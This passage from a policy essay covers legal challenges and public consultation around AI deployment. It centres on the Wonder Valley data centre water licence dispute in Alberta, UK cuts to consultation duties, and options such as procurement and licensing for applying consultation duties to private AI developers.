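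Cost deters many people who notice a decision in time to challenge it. In England the losing side usually pays the winner's legal costs. In environmental cases the rules normally cap what a losing claimant pays at £5,000 for an individual and £10,000 for an organisation, because the Aarhus Convention requires that such cases not be prohibitively expensive. A claimant challenging a fraud-detection model would have to ask for a cap, and the court could refuse. Anyone who wants a project stopped before trial may also have to promise to compensate the other side if they lose, which few charities could risk over a large contract.

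### Wonder Valley

All of these obstacles appear in a dispute over the Wonder Valley data centre campus in north-west Alberta. O'Leary Digital, backed by the investor Kevin O'Leary, plans to spend $70 billion on the campus and wants it to have 7.5 gigawatts of power. The case is about infrastructure, specifically river water, and will not decide how anyone may use an AI system.

The site is in an industrial zone run by the Municipal District of Greenview, a rural local authority. Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation has reserve land near the Smoky River and treaty rights to hunt, fish and trap in the area. When Alberta consulted the Nation about transferring the land to Greenview in 2020 and 2021, the Nation raised 57 concerns about water. By its account, officials replied that they would deal with environmental concerns about water when particular projects applied to use it.

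Greenview first sought 24 million cubic metres of river water a year. According to Mach (2026), in *First Nation's lawsuit challenging license to divert water*, Alberta decided that Greenview would have to consult the Nation. Greenview neither notified nor consulted it, but the province still gave Greenview a preliminary certificate. The official in charge of the licence later said that the province had advertised the application on a website in 2021 and in a local newspaper in 2022, and that nobody had objected. Those notices would have helped only if someone at the Nation had seen them.

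Greenview then applied for six million cubic metres, a quarter of the amount. This time the province's Aboriginal Consultation Office decided that the effect on treaty rights would be "negligible" and that Greenview need not consult the Nation. The office made this decision in six days, by the Nation's account, and did not tell the Nation about it.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | Alberta issues the preliminary certificate for 24 million cubic metres |
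| 21 November 2024 | The consultation office decides that the six million need no consultation |
| December 2024 | Alberta, Greenview and O'Leary announce the project |
| 10 February 2025 | Greenview applies for the smaller licence |
| 14 February 2025 | A minister writes to the Nation that nobody has applied |
| 7 April 2025 | Alberta issues the licence |
| 7 October 2025 | The Nation sues Alberta and Greenview |
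| 16 December 2025 | O'Leary Digital asks the court to strike out the case |
| April 2026 | An appeal board rejects the Nation's separate appeal, and Alberta exempts the project from environmental assessment |
| 13 August 2026 | The court lets the lawsuit continue and keeps the company out of it |
| 21 August 2026 | O'Leary Digital appeals |
| September and October 2026 | The Nation applies for two more judicial reviews |
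| December 2026 | The court is due to hear the challenge to the licence |

The Nation sued six months to the day after Alberta issued the licence. It had first gone to the Alberta Environmental Appeals Board, whose decision, *Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation v Designated Director under the Water Act* (2026), contains the best evidence for the province. The six million cubic metres are about 0.06 per cent of the river's annual flow. Greenview may pump only in the ice-free months and must reduce or stop pumping when the river runs low. The board held that the Nation could not appeal because, although it had an interest in the river, it had offered no evidence that this licence would harm that interest.

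The Nation replied that it lacked evidence because nobody had consulted it. If consulted, it said, it would have visited the site, interviewed elders and trapline holders, and hired experts. The board answered that the Nation had had seven months to do this. That is a fair point about hiring a hydrologist, but the Nation says wildfires left it with a $19 million deficit. It also received the consultation office's reasoning only in January 2026, about three weeks before its main submissions were due. Alberta's Court of Appeal was similarly strict in June 2026, holding that another First Nation could not seek a regulatory appeal over an oilfield waste site. Ignasiak, McDonough and Lazurko (2026), in *No Standing Without Specifics*, read that ruling as confirming that general concern about cumulative effects cannot replace evidence.

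The board's finding does not settle the lawsuit, because the board has no power to rule on whether Alberta consulted properly. The court will probably have to decide whether the smaller licence was a separate project or the first instalment of a larger one. The province can argue that a licence taking so little water cannot harm anyone's rights, and Canadian courts do not require consultation about speculative harm. The Nation can point out that the smaller licence looks like a first instalment because it is interim, and Alberta will cancel it if it grants the full 24 million.

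Alberta thought the full amount required consultation, though it would be only about 0.22 per cent of the annual flow. It is not obvious, then, why 0.06 per cent requires nothing, when even a minor harm on the *Haida Nation* scale calls for notice. The province might reply that the larger amount came with larger works, or that the 24 million also required little more than notice. A court could accept either answer, but Alberta would have to explain why it gave no notice of the smaller licence.

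The 13 August ruling was about who could take part in the case. O'Leary Digital argued that the Nation should have served the lawsuit on it within six months because the company had a contract to acquire the licence from Greenview. It gave the court a copy of the 59-page contract with only five readable pages. Justice P.K. Johal found the company's interest "contingent and speculative" and refused to strike out the case or let the company join it. The ruling did not decide whether Alberta had met its duty to consult, cancel the licence or halt the project, as Windspeaker's *O'Leary Digital appeal adds new front* explains. The company told Windspeaker that its plans had not changed.

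The two newer cases concern more than water. Weisberg (2026), in *Kevin O'Leary-backed data centre campus facing 3 judicial reviews by First Nation*, reports that the September application challenges the exemption from environmental assessment as irrational and procedurally unfair. The October application challenges Alberta's decision to consult at the "lowest possible level", which gave the Nation 15 working days to respond to the project plans. Data centres are not on Alberta's list of activities that require an environmental assessment, but officials can order one if cumulative effects may be significant. The Environmental Law Centre's *Early indications are that environmental assessments are not being required* warns that the lack of assessments limits what people will know about the effects of data centres.

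Besides Wonder Valley, the Aboriginal Consultation Office recommended no consultation on another project in the province, a one-gigawatt data centre at Olds with its own gas power plant and a planned life of 100 years. The recommendation may have been right, since the duty to consult depends on whose rights a particular site affects.

The court has not yet decided whether Alberta owed the Nation consultation on the smaller licence, or what remedy it would choose if so. The company's appeal and the two newer cases are also undecided. If the court quashed the licence, Greenview could consult the Nation and apply again. Quashing it would do far more good now than after the company had built data centres that depend on the water.

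### Whether courts can keep up with AI

By the December hearing, the water licence will be about 20 months old. In the first nine of those months, OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. If a challenge to the deployment of GPT-5 had followed the same timetable, the hearing would come after most customers had stopped using the model.

Other cases took even longer. The Inuit of Clyde River waited three years from the regulator's approval to the Supreme Court's judgment, and the first Trans Mountain approval stood for 21 months. Courts can move faster when they have to. The High Court ruled on the West Midlands police powers about six weeks after the Home Secretary's decision, in time for the election that May. Most of the French orders suspending AI tools were interim orders issued quickly.

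Slow litigation matters less in a challenge to a data centre, which may use a river for decades. It also matters less in a challenge to a government programme than in one to a particular model. The welfare department's vendor might replace its model four times during a lawsuit, but the department would still be scoring claims and withholding payments. Claimants should challenge the decision to score claims at all and use the current model's errors as evidence. Otherwise the department could install an update and tell the judge that the case no longer matters.

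Litigation is least useful against a general chatbot that a company releases to everyone at once. Even if someone had a right to be consulted, millions of people could be using the chatbot before a judge had read the filings, and a quick interim order would have to be based on very little evidence.

### The UK government's cuts to consultation

A majority government can remove a statutory consultation duty, as British Columbia's government plans to do with its UNDRIP law. The UK has no constitutional duty to consult like Canada's, and its government has begun to cut consultation requirements in all areas.

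On 26 March 2026, UK ministers announced a "higher bar" for putting new consultation duties into legislation and said they would use AI to find disproportionate existing ones. A pilot had found 131 consultation requirements in ten pieces of legislation, according to the government's *Ministers rip up consultation culture*. Asked what the higher bar would be, a minister said the government should consult only when this is "the most effective tool for good policymaking" (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026).

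The government went further in September, when ministers told departments to consult only where there was a clear reason. By then its AI tool had found about 7,000 consultation duties in legislation. Ministers also planned a fixed window for legal challenges and extra protection from the courts for the most important infrastructure projects, and promised new guidance on public participation. MLex's *UK govt promises to reduce consultations in drive to speed up decisions* (2026) suggests that the change could affect the government's frequent calls for evidence on AI and data policy.

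Some of the consultations the government cites are hard to defend. The UK government's *'Box-ticking' consultations scrapped to speed up delivery* reports that it asked the public about microchipping cats three times between 2019 and 2023. PoliticsHome's *We cannot let the state be slowed by its own procedures* describes a 2018 consultation, which officials decided to repeat in 2023, on whether a handful of walkers could cross a small piece of ground in Lancashire on Sundays. Unnecessary consultations like these take up officials' time and lead people to think that replying is pointless.

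The government's main example of harm is a seven-year delay in adding folic acid, which prevents some birth defects, to flour. It blames duplicate consultations. But the public consultations in 2019 and 2022 were open for only about 12 weeks each, and ministers took two years to respond to the first. Much of the delay came from what officials did between consultations. The Home Office was similarly slow to publish its response on facial recognition. Holding fewer consultations would remove some of these gaps, but so would a deadline for responding to each one.

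There is also evidence that poor consultation causes delay. The Home Secretary rushed the West Midlands consultation to meet an election deadline, lost in court, and missed the deadline. After the court quashed the first Trans Mountain approval, Canada needed almost ten months to approve the expansion again. Santos lost more than a year in Australia after emailing the wrong people. Jenner & Block's *Government Pressure on Regulators Could Prompt Premature AI Adoption* predicts that regulators who hurry, and use AI to do so, will face more judicial reviews and end up slower. This is the law firm's opinion, and the article gives no figures.

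These cases are a biased sample, because judges see the consultations that went wrong. Thousands of other consultations may have added a few months each and changed nothing, as the government complains, or they may have prevented mistakes that nobody would record. The count of 7,000 duties doesn't help much either, because it doesn't show how often officials have to follow each one or how long that takes. Settling the argument would require comparing similar decisions made with and without consultation, including the time spent in court and on correcting errors.

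In *Clearing the consultation sludge is welcome*, written for the Institute for Government, a think tank, Dzimwasha and Hodgkin support reviewing these requirements but argue that good policy still needs meaningful engagement. Spotlight on Corruption is more worried in *The government's plans for consultations could threaten public trust in politics* (2026), which cites figures showing that 72 per cent of people feel powerless to influence decisions affecting their lives. The group wanted ministers to improve consultations instead.

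The effect on AI decisions depends largely on which consultation duties are removed. The March announcement accepted that consultation is "necessary and helpful" where a policy affects many complex groups, and a fraud model for 200,000 households fits that description quite well. Repealing a statutory duty would leave the common-law duties in place, but a department told to consult less will make fewer of the promises to consult that can create those duties.

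### Reaching private AI developers

Most consultation duties bind public bodies, but private companies develop most advanced AI. Legislators could impose such duties on these companies through four existing kinds of law.

First, a company that needs land, water or power for a data centre has to get permits from a public authority, which may have to consult before it agrees. The Government of Alberta lists Crown consultation among the legal requirements that may apply to a data centre, where the project may affect Aboriginal or treaty rights. At Wonder Valley, O'Leary Digital has no duty to consult, but it could lose the water it needs if a court finds that Alberta failed to do so, and it may not be able to join the case. Fasken's *Dispute Over AI Data Centre Water Rights Continues* (2026) concludes that developers should take part in the permit process directly and talk to Indigenous nations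 early.

However, permits cover only the physical side of AI. An authority considering a water licence for a data centre can ask about drought but has little reason to ask whether the models trained there will discriminate. A company can also build somewhere with weaker rules.

Public procurement is better suited to questions about how a system behaves. Without a new statute, a government buying a fraud model can require the vendor to supply test results, send engineers to public meetings and accept changes that come out of them. But these contract terms cover only what the government buys, and a small agency has little bargaining power with a large AI company. Several agencies could get better terms by agreeing on a standard contract.

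Employment law already applies to private firms, as the French and German rules show. It binds the employer that uses the tool and affects the developer indirectly, when a customer's works council asks how the software rates staff and the customer passes the question on. A developer that wants to sell to large European employers has a commercial reason to prepare good answers. None of this helps people outside the workplace, such as job applicants whom a hiring tool rejects.

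Licensing would apply to the developer itself. A legislature could forbid companies to release certain AI systems without a regulator's approval, and require the regulator to consult before granting it. But licensing does not have to include consultation. China already requires security assessments and algorithm filings for generative AI services that could influence public opinion, without consulting the public about each one.

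Licensing also has the largest drawbacks. Small developers would struggle to pay for it, and companies with a licence would have a reason to want the rules kept strict. Consulting on every release would be impractical for a company that updates its models every few weeks. A regulator could instead consult once a year on the conditions that all licensed models must meet, and separately when a company wanted to do something the conditions did not cover, such as letting a model make decisions about medical treatment. People would have less say over any particular model, but they could respond before its release, and anyone who thought the consultation unfair could challenge the conditions in court without needing a ruling before the next release.
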